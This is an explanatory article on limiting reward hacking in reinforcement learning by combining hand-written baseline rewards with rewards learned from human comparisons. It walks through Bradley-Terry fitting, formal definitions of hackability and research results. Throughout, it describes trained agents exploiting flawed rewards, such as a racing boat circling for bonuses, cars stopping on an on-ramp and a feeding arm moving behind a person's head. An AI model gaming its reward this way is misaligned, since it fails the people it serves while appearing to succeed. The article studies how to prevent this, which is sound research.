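# Combining a human-specified baseline objective with rewards learned from preferences to limit reward hacking

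## What is being combined, and how each part can be exploited

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it did. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. For a robot, engineers can write the reward by hand as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, fit it to people's judgements of what the robot did, or combine the two. The reason to combine them is that training tends to exploit the errors in either kind of reward, and a formula is often wrong in different situations from a fitted model.

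Suppose a robot arm feeds a person who cannot hold a spoon. At each time step, the state is the positions of the joints, the spoon and the person's mouth, and the action is a small movement of the joints. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The engineers set the reward to minus the distance, in metres, between spoon and mouth, so a run in which the spoon is 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1 metres away earns −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The full run is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the return is −0.3 − 0.18 − 0.081 = −0.561. An arm that stays still at 0.3 metres for all three steps has a return of −0.813, so training favours moving towards the mouth. Because policies and the world both involve chance, the goal of training is to maximise the expected return, written J(π) for a policy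 π.

The formula has no term for speed, spilled food or whether the person is ready for another mouthful. A reward like this, which people specify before anyone collects preferences, is a baseline objective; papers also call it the proxy, prior or formal reward. The ground-truth reward captures everything people want. Nobody can observe it in a real kitchen, but in a simulated study the experimenters write one and hide it from the agent, which lets them measure how far a trained policy falls short.

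### Learning a reward from comparisons

People who can't write a reward function can often tell which of two attempts was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses these judgments to train deep neural networks in a loop. It follows Akrour and colleagues (2012), who asked people to compare whole trajectories on much smaller problems.

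1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward predicted by a second network, the reward model.
2. The method cuts short segments out of those trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs, as video clips of one to two seconds. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out.
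3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the new predictions go back to step 1.

The function that comes out of step 3 is a preference reward. To fit it, one needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and choices, which are not. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two segments, o and a for the observations and actions in them, and r̂ for the preference reward. The model's probability that a person prefers the first segment is

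$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Say the rewards in the first clip add up to 3 and those in the second to 1. The probability is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Fitting then means choosing r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the database D of recorded choices:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs in } D} \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

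The minus sign applies to the whole sum. p is the model's probability, from the formula above, that the person prefers the first clip of the pair, and y is 1 if they chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and one half for a tie. If the person in the example chose the first clip, the pair adds −log 0.88, about 0.13, to the loss. If they chose the second, it adds about 2.13, and fitting the model moves the two clips' reward sums closer together or reverses their order.

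The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted choices for clips of equal length. The scale of the reward is also only loosely determined. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, called it arbitrary and regularly rescaled their learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial. This complicates adding the preference reward to a hand-written one, because the hand-written one comes in units such as metres.

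The method needs little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds on average. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Many later experiments save human time by replacing the person with a scripted teacher, a program that labels each pair from the ground-truth reward. Scripted labels are an acceptable but inexact substitute. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, except on one walking task where human labels worked better.

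The Bradley-Terry link assumes that people choose by the reward accrued within the clip, which may not be a very good assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point to work that casts doubt on it. It could fail, for example, when someone watches the spoon veer towards the person's eye and marks the clip down for where the spoon is heading, though little has gone wrong yet. Christiano and colleagues made a smaller allowance for human error by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead ask for comparisons of whole trajectories, to reduce the harm from a wrong model of human choice.

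### Two definitions of reward hacking

Informally, reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward but badly on the ground-truth reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting bonus items and never follows the course. The informal definition doesn't specify how badly the agent must score on the ground-truth reward, or whether every reward function counts as hackable.

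Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, a pair of rewards is hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 by the ground-truth reward. If the engineers reward only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the two rewards never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If they reward only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true values are 1 and 2. Rewarding every room but with the wrong values can also make the pair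 hackable. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, a reward of 1 for every room ranks the attic plus the bedroom above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together are worth 2.5.

Some simplifications that look safe become hackable once the robot may randomise. With the training reward that ignores the kitchen, for example, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a higher expected training reward than one that cleans only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but a lower ground-truth reward (0.5 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This holds because a policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, which makes it linear in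 the visit counts. If the visit counts of the available policies fill a region with any volume, and the two rewards order that region differently, some small change of policy will raise one return and lower the other.

Considering only a finite list of policies helps, but considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the training reward does not, because their visit counts also fill out a region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both results and slightly corrects the one about finite lists by adding a condition that rules out lists whose visit counts all lie on one line.

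Skalse and colleagues concede that this standard is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even when no training run would ever find the misranked policy. They add that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, citing experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately wrote flawed rewards by hand and got reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Still, the theorem applies to a reward that combines a baseline objective with a preference reward, since the combination is itself a reward function. Unless it happens to rank all policies as the ground truth does, it is hackable too. Combining the two can make damaging misrankings rarer or keep training away from them, but it cannot eliminate them.

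Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that fits how people really come up with rewards. Designers, they argue, picture some ordinary range of behaviour and write a reward that tracks their goal within it. Accordingly they start from a reference policy, which they call the base policy: an existing and usually imperfect way of doing the task. A training reward R̃ qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the ground-truth reward R over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking has occurred when a policy π optimised for R̃ satisfies

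$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

that is, when it does worse by the ground truth than the policy people started with. The correlation holds where the designers were looking, training moves the agent somewhere else, and there it breaks down.

In one of their test cases, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The training reward function also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered. Their reference policy reached a ground-truth score of 5.86. A policy trained on the flawed reward without restraint reached 2.35, and one trained directly on the ground truth reached 8.54 (medians over five runs). By the inequality above, the unrestrained policy hacked its reward.

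The second definition seems more useful for practical work because it depends on whether harm has happened and supplies a threshold. It applies equally to hand-written and learned rewards, and it excludes trivial cases such as training on the negative of what one wants, which fails the correlation test. Its drawback is that the result depends on the reference policy. If that policy is poor, an agent that exploits its reward quite freely can still slightly outperform it, and the definition would not count this as reward hacking.

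### How each kind of reward goes wrong

A hand-written reward goes wrong by leaving things out or by weighting them badly. Laidlaw and colleagues use a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets the level of lockdown and the flawed reward omits the political damage that certain decisions cause. They also use a simulator of diabetes patients in which the policy gives insulin and the flawed reward puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace many such failures to over-optimism. Designers misjudge how small rewards accumulate over a long run, or they mispredict which actions will earn the most. For example, a designer who rewards average traffic speed gets cars that block the on-ramps.

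A reward learned from people's choices can also be exploited. It is accurate in situations covered by the comparisons it was fitted to and close to guesswork elsewhere, and training a policy to maximize predicted reward readily leads it into situations the comparisons don't cover.

The clearest measurements come from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For three simulated arm tasks (reaching a target, feeding a person, scratching an itch), they had a scripted teacher label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, fitted a preference reward to the labels, and trained one policy on that reward and another on the ground-truth reward. In the last two columns below, the first figure is for the policy trained on the preference reward and the second is for the policy trained on the ground truth.

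| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Ground-truth return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The feeding arm moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Nearly all the trajectories in the data approached the mouth from the front, where moving further back also means moving closer to the mouth. The learned reward therefore depended on the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, while the ground truth depends on the distance, and nothing in the data penalised this mistake. As the spoon moved behind the head, the preference reward kept rising. It scored the bad policy at 277 and the good one at 124, so the fault lay in the reward, not the training algorithm.

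High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a preference reward is fit to train on, since the held-out pairs come from the same region as the rest. Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training began, which is the hard case for this kind of learning, whereas the 2017 loop keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's current behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, they too got odd results, including a Pong player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent hacking in Atari games only with frozen feedback. Fresh comparisons therefore help a great deal, but people have to keep providing them for as long as training lasts.

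### Two jobs for a combination

These two patterns of error suggest two different reasons to combine, and they call for trust in different things.

In the first, the baseline objective limits the preference reward. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, aim to use people's preferences to reduce the work of engineering robot rewards. They first narrow the space of policies with baseline objectives designed beforehand, then ask for human attention. The feeding arm shows why that could work. Suppose the preference reward rises by 1 for every centimetre the spoon travels past the mouth, and a baseline objective based on true distance falls by 1. If the agent trains on the baseline plus w times the preference reward, each centimetre of overshoot changes its reward by w − 1, so the arm has a reason to go behind the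 head only if w is above 1. The protection also covers only what the designers included in the baseline.

The second job is the reverse, using preferences to correct the baseline objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for this on grounds of cost. Preference datasets are expensive, but a hand-written reward may be wrong about only a few kinds of event, and correcting those should take fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Here the baseline is the part suspected of being wrong, so it should not override people's choices.

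Neither arrangement helps where both parts are wrong about the same thing. If the formula has no term for the speed of the spoon and no one compared a fast approach with a slow one, the combined reward won't account for speed either. Combining the two can also make things worse if a badly fitted preference reward adds loopholes to a sound baseline.

### The decisions, and three forms of combination

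The designer of such a system first has to write the baseline objective and see how a policy trained on it alone behaves, because that determines which of the two jobs needs doing. The designer then chooses how to combine the baseline with the learned reward, and sets the weight or limit that controls the combination. If agents already exploit the baseline, reweighting may not be enough, and the designer may need to add a learned correction. Finally, the designer needs to check the trained policy against something other than the reward it was trained on.

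The simplest form is a weighted sum. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), a study of robots that navigate around people, uses

$$r = \lambda\,\hat r + (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{core}}$$

with r̂ the preference reward, r_core the original navigation reward and the weight λ at 0.2. The preference reward here is a complete reward in its own right, and the two parts meet only when the policy trains.

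A constraint or penalty keeps the baseline objective and the preference reward separate for longer. A designer can maximise the preference reward subject to a minimum return on the baseline objective, so that no amount of predicted approval can make up for falling below the minimum. Or the designer can subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from a reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives some support to these methods, because they conclude from it that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation itself.

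In the third form, a learned correction, the agent trains on the baseline objective plus a residual, a term fitted to people's choices. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) assumes that the true reward of a robot's task is the sum of a prior part and a learned remainder. The formula resembles a weighted sum, but the residual is fitted by putting the whole sum into the Bradley-Terry model, so it only has to correct what the baseline gets wrong. Suppose the baseline gives two clips totals of 3 and 1, and the residual is still zero. If a person prefers the first clip, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss and barely changes the residual. Preferring the second adds 2.13, and the residual must favour that clip by more than 2 before the model predicts that choice.

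## Writing the baseline objective and testing it alone

Most hand-written baselines are weighted sums of features, a feature being any number that the designers can compute from the robot's state and action. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, wrote one for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to fly vertical loops one after another:

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{circ}} - 3\,p_{\text{plane}} - \sum_i k_i\,p_i$$

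Here r_circ is the drone's speed along a target circle, up to a cap, and p_plane is its distance from the plane of that circle. Each p_i measures rapid jitter in one of the control commands, with a weight k_i of 0.008 or less. The weights set the trade-offs between these terms. With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, being a metre out of the plane lowers the reward by 3 per time step, as much as losing 6 metres per second of speed.

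The jitter penalty shows what a baseline can contribute that preferences can't. People comparing clips of a flight can see its path, but Merk and colleagues point out that they can't see control-level quantities such as energy use. A reward learned from their preferences will barely learn to penalise what they can't see, so those quantities belong in the baseline. Smoothness and timing are better learned from preferences, because people notice them at once but struggle to write them as a sum over single time steps.

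### Where a baseline can come from

A hand-written formula needs no data, and an engineer can read it term by term, but finding good weights is harder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual routine: write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward to remove the unwanted incentive, and repeat. They conjecture that this often works eventually, but that it is slow and requires expertise in reinforcement learning that many doctors or traffic planners don't have.

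A language model can take over much of that routine. *Eureka* (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions as program code and revise them over several rounds using feedback on their performance. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks (Isaac) and on 15 of 20 in another (Dexterity). With the weaker GPT-3.5, the results were worse but still at or above the human level on most Isaac tasks. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but still outperformed them. This makes it harder for a designer to vouch for the formula, because it may work for reasons that nobody had in mind. The search also needs a measure of success to compare candidates, which simulated benchmarks have but a new household task may not.

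Where people can do the task themselves, inverse reinforcement learning is an option. The algorithm observes roughly optimal demonstrations and infers the reward that the demonstrator seems to be maximising. This suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe, but it requires a skilled demonstrator, and few people can fly a drone through repeated loops. The inferred reward also depends on the situations in the demonstrations, so it shares the main weakness of a reward learned from preferences. *Residual Reward Models* uses a reward inferred this way as one of its starting points for a learned correction, and also tries a hand-written reward with its sign reversed.

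### Wrong weights, wrong variables, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sorted designers' mistakes into three types in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulators of traffic, pandemic response and insulin dosing, and for an Atari game about flying a plane over a river. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored the agents on a true reward, which the researchers had also written. The last column of the table counts the cases in which they marked the true reward as falling.

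| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example from traffic control | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights ("misweighting") | The reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong variables ("ontological") | The reward measures the goal by a different quantity | Average speed in place of average commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | The reward measures the right thing in too few places or at too few times | Speed measured only near the point where roads merge | 1 of 1 |

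The best-known case uses average speed as the objective. A policy controlled some of the cars that had to merge from an on-ramp onto a busy highway. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars. It also raised average commute time, because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

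Nine cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are mostly safe, and one of the cases that seemed harmless was not. In the Atari game, the true reward was for staying alive and moving smoothly, and the flawed one gave smoothness too little weight. Making the network larger did no harm, but with longer training the true reward rose alongside the flawed one for a while and then fell. Rewarding the wrong variable, on the other hand, can turn out well. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used game points as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

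Whether a reward counts as flawed also depends on whose goals it is judged against. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues considered a patient who can't afford to spend more, and treated expected treatment cost as the true reward and health risk as the flawed one. The larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same simulator but treat health as the true goal and saving money as the flawed one.

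Correlation with the goal does little to prevent reward hacking. Hacking occurred even though the flawed and true rewards correlated positively in all four simulators, often strongly, except in the case of average speed. The correlation was weaker for fully trained policies than for policies less than 1% of the way through training.

### Which errors do harm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a reward over-optimistic if it is nowhere lower than the ground truth, and they equate such rewards with the harmful errors in a theory by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. The theory is about policy gradient, the family of algorithms that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise the expected reward. It covers a single decision among a fixed list of outputs. If the outputs share no features, each output y has a score, and its probability is proportional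 to the exponential of that score. Training changes the score at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) its reward, and V the expected reward over all outputs. An output gains only if its reward is above average, and it gains slowly if it is rare.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre output's score grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284, and the best one's at 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016. Training moves towards the mediocre output and can stay near it for a very long time. If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average drops to −0.98 and only the best output's score rises, so the error speeds up learning.

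So it matters which output the error concerns:

- Too high a reward for a bad output can cause reward hacking if it exceeds the reward of the best output. Even a middling reward does harm if the bad output is common at the start, because training stalls there.
- Too low a reward is usually harmless when it falls below the average, unless it falls on the best output. On a common but mediocre output it can help.
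- An error on an output that is very rare at the start makes almost no difference.

The last point has a limitation that matters for robots. The proof requires a behaviour's initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so for any given rare behaviour the guarantee no longer holds if training goes on long enough. That seems to fit the Atari case, where the harm came with longer training.

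Equating over-optimism with harm is therefore a bit too simple. An over-optimistic reward may be harmless if it is for something the agent almost never does, and a pessimistic reward for the best behaviour is a problem. The idea still works fairly well as a rule of thumb for designers, who can give a low score to any behaviour they are unsure about, as long as it isn't the goal.

The theory is also relevant to partial credit, which most robot rewards give. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions. When it already followed one far more often than the other, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both designs tended to work. But there were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked. Their advice also depends on the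 untrained policy sometimes succeeding by chance. A robot arm that starts with random movements may never get a spoon into a mouth, so it may need a distance term to start learning.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat a hand-written formula as evidence about its goal rather than as the definition of that goal. The robot should interpret the formula in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

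In their example, a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward function gives lava no meaningful value, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight in.

To formalise this, write a reward as a weighted sum w·φ, where φ counts the features of a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Alice writes weights w̃, while the weights she really wants are w\*. The model assumes that she is more likely to write w̃ the better the resulting behaviour is, by her real standards, in the training environment M̃:

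$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

The expectation is over the trajectories ξ that a robot would follow in M̃ if it maximised w̃, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w\* given the w̃ she wrote.

A candidate under which Alice loves grass loses probability, because her formula keeps the robot off the grass, which would be poor design if she loved it. Two candidates that differ only in the value of lava, one neutral and one strongly negative, explain her formula equally well. The training maps have no lava, so the lava count is zero and its weight has no effect. The robot therefore remains just as unsure about lava as it was before it read the formula.

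Uncertainty alone doesn't change the behaviour of a robot that maximises expected reward, because it acts on the average of the candidate rewards. If lava's average is zero, the robot drives into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of candidate weights and score each step of a route by the lowest reward any of them gives. If the sampled values for a lava cell run from −3 to 3, the cell counts as −3 and the robot goes round it.

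In grid-world tests of inverse reward design, 5% of the cells in the new maps were lava. The robot using this method entered lava less often than one that took its reward formula literally, even when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. It also did better in a reward-hacking test where two sensors agreed during training about what was a target but later disagreed. Performance was clearly worse when the formula relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

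The method has not solved the problem for real robots. Inference requires solving planning problems repeatedly, the reward must be linear in known features, and a robot that assumes the worst also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on the algorithm. If the engineers of the feeding arm only pictured a person sitting upright with an open mouth, their distance formula is good evidence about that case and almost none about a person who is coughing. With a single fixed weight, the robot trusts the baseline equally in both cases. By this argument, it should trust the baseline less in the second case, and designers should ask people about that case first. To do this, designers need to keep a list of the situations they considered along with the formula, which takes almost no effort.

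### Testing the baseline alone

A reasonable way to test the baseline by itself has four steps.

1. Check some pairs with an obvious answer. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and computed the return of a car that crashes and of a car that stays idle. Seven of the nine preferred the crash. This check needs no training at all.
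2. Train a policy on the baseline alone, with the network size, control precision and training time planned for the final system. Pan and colleagues found sudden shifts to bad behaviour as networks grew in four of their nine cases, so a small pilot can look fine and mean little.
3. Watch the policy in many situations, including dull ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searched for driving scenes that would help a simulated designer improve a reward. Its choices beat both random scenes and scenes picked for apparent difficulty, and one of the useful ones was a rather empty road with two other vehicles, on which the car crashed.
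4. Ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and count how often the baseline ranks them the same way. Some of the pairs should come from the policy trained in step 2, since that is where an exploited error will show.

For step 4 the simplest measure is the percentage of agreement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score that also handles ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In the form that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives, it is

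$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the drone study, Merk and colleagues wanted to learn acrobatic flight from comparisons alone, without adding the hand-written formula to the learned reward. They used an ensemble of five reward networks and measured uncertainty by the spread of the five predictions. This uncertainty enters the model of people's choices and gives the policy a bonus for exploring where the networks disagree. In their main simulated experiment, a scripted teacher used the formula to label 1,000 pairs of short clips. The resulting policies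 scored 382 points on the formula, or 88.4% of the 432 points scored by policies trained on it directly. A standard preference method scored 239, or 55.2%. These are averages over three runs with large spreads (±81 for the new method and ±191 for direct training).

The 88.4% thus measures how well the method recovers a formula from choices the formula generated, not how good the formula is. To test the formula, a person labelled another 1,000 pairs. Leaving out 76 ties, the person and the formula agreed on 561 pairs and disagreed on 363. That is 60.7% agreement, where chance would give 50%. The coefficient is (561 − 363) / √(924 × 1,000), or about 0.21.

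The annotator was the engineer who designed the formula, so ignorance of the task can't explain the gap. Merk and colleagues blame the limits of hand-written rewards, which is probably part of the explanation. However, there was only one annotator, and nobody measured how often they would judge the same pair the same way twice. The method also picked many of the pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be hard to judge. The formula also penalises jittery commands that a viewer can't see, so its score may have been better informed than the annotator's choice in some of the 363 cases.

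Despite the low agreement, policies trained directly on the formula flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone, as did policies trained on the engineer's choices. Merk and colleagues also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone. They didn't ask people which of the finished policies they preferred, or test for reward hacking.

A good agreement score can be a weak predictor of how well the trained policy will perform. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 different reward models each and checked whether the more accurate reward models led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they used a refined accuracy score that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They did not run a comparable test on robots, but their finding is a reason to give watching the trained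 policy at least as much weight as the agreement score.

If the policy trained on the baseline alone does the task and people mainly disagree about its style, as with the drone, the baseline can stay as a limit while preferences determine the rest. If that policy fails at the task, as when the cars stop on the ramp, preferences have to be able to override the baseline.

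## Training on a weighted sum of baseline and preference rewards

When a policy trained on the baseline alone already does the task, the simplest way to bring in people's preferences is to add the two rewards together. Write B(π) for the expected return of a policy π on the baseline objective and P(π) for its expected return on the preference reward. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the agent trains to maximise

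$$(1-w)\,B(\pi) + w\,P(\pi)$$

The agent trains only on the baseline when w = 0 and only on the preference reward when w = 1. Because a return is a sum of rewards, adding the two rewards at every time step gives the same result as adding the two returns at the end.

Marta and colleagues set out their approach for robots in 2023. They treat the baseline objective and people's preferences as separate objectives, so that designers can control how far training pursues each. The paper's abstract gives the sequence:

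1. Designers write the baseline objective, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an optimal policy on it.
2. People compare pairs of trajectories.
3. The method fits a reward estimator, which is the preference reward, to their answers.
4. Training with this estimator produces Pareto-optimal policies that include behaviour people preferred.

In a user study, they collected comparisons from real people and used them to train a policy for social navigation, in which a robot has to reach a goal among pedestrians. In the abstract, they claim that the method is sample-efficient, meaning it needs few comparisons, but they give no figures and make no claim about reward hacking. The study is therefore evidence that the whole sequence runs on human answers, but the argument that the method protects against reward hacking has to rest on the mathematics of the sum and on related experiments.

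Social navigation suits a combined reward because a formula can easily score progress and collisions but not good manners. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) used a similar simulated task and let people explain their choices in words. One person preferred a run because the robot stayed further from people and walls and moved more slowly. A slower robot takes longer to arrive, so following this preference somewhat reduces the return on a baseline that rewards progress.

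In *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Marta (2025) argues from such conflicts that a single-valued reward function can't capture most human goals, and adds that most robot tasks already have a predefined goal, such as reaching a waypoint. This argument is limited, because once someone fixes w, the weighted sum is itself a single-valued reward. Keeping the objectives separate helps before then, because designers can train policies at several weights, watch them, and choose a trade-off they couldn't have quantified beforehand.

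### Pareto-optimal policies

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Any policy that maximises the weighted sum, with w strictly between 0 and 1, is Pareto-optimal, because a policy with a higher return on one objective and at least as high a return on the other would have a higher weighted sum.

Suppose a robot must cross a hall where a group of people stand talking, and it can follow one of four policies. The numbers in this example are invented.

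| Policy | B | P | Sum at w = 0.1 | Sum at w = 0.25 | Sum at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the group | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Slight detour | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 8.25 | 7.5 |
| Wide detour | 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Wide detour with a long pause | 5 | 7 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The detour with a pause never has the highest weighted sum, because the plain wide detour beats it on both objectives. Going straight through has the highest sum for weights below about 0.14, the slight detour for weights between about 0.14 and 0.43, and the wide detour for weights above that.

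A weighted sum can also miss a policy that people might want. A fifth policy, in which the robot slows down and passes at a moderate distance, could have B = 7.2 and P = 8. None of the other four beats it on both objectives, yet it doesn't have the highest sum at any w. It comes closest at w = 0.43, where its sum is 7.5 and the two detours tie at about 7.7.

In terms of average reward, this loses nothing. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the slight and the wide detour averages 7.5 on the baseline and 8 on the preference reward, which is better than the fifth policy. But pedestrians might well prefer a robot that behaves the same way every time, and a preference reward that scores one trajectory at a time can't represent that preference.

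Pareto optimality also depends on the fitted preference reward, including its errors. Tien and colleagues' preference reward ranked the feeding arm that went behind the person's head above the one that fed people properly. So the good policy does not beat the bad one on both objectives, no matter how sound the baseline is, and which of them has the higher weighted sum depends on the weight.

### Why starting from a trained baseline policy saves questions

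Learning a task from preferences alone takes many comparisons. *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020) criticizes earlier work for needing thousands of them to train Atari agents this way. It proposes using ordinary training first to produce an adaptable navigation agent, then using Bayesian deep learning to tune the agent's parameters quickly at test time.

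A baseline reward can reduce the number of human comparisons needed because it already predicts many of the answers. For example, a navigation robot that starts from scratch spins on the spot, stalls and runs into walls early in training. People who compare two such clips will mostly choose the one where the robot gets nearer the goal or hits fewer things, and the baseline already scores both distance and collisions. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the baseline predicts the answer with well-calibrated 95% confidence, the answer provides about 0.29 bits on average.

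After training on the baseline, the robot usually reaches the goal without a collision in both clips. The clips then have similar baseline returns, so the person's choice depends on something the baseline formula leaves out, such as how near the robot came to a pedestrian. Marta and colleagues narrow the policy space first so that people don't have to compare clips the baseline could already rank.

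The answers also become easier to interpret. A choice alone doesn't show why the person made it. Holk and colleagues give the example of someone who rejects a trajectory because the robot went needlessly close to a group of people. If the robot also failed to arrive in that trajectory, a reward model could attribute the choice to arriving. A weighted sum would then count arriving twice, once in each reward, and might barely count the person's real concern. That mistake is much less likely if the robot arrives in both trajectories.

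*PREDILECT* deals with the same ambiguity by getting more information from each answer. A language model identifies which features the person praised or criticised in their comment, such as speed or distance to people. The method then finds the part of the trajectory where that feature was highest or lowest, and fits the reward model to give that part a higher or lower reward. Designers could combine this with a trained baseline policy, which improves the questions people are asked.

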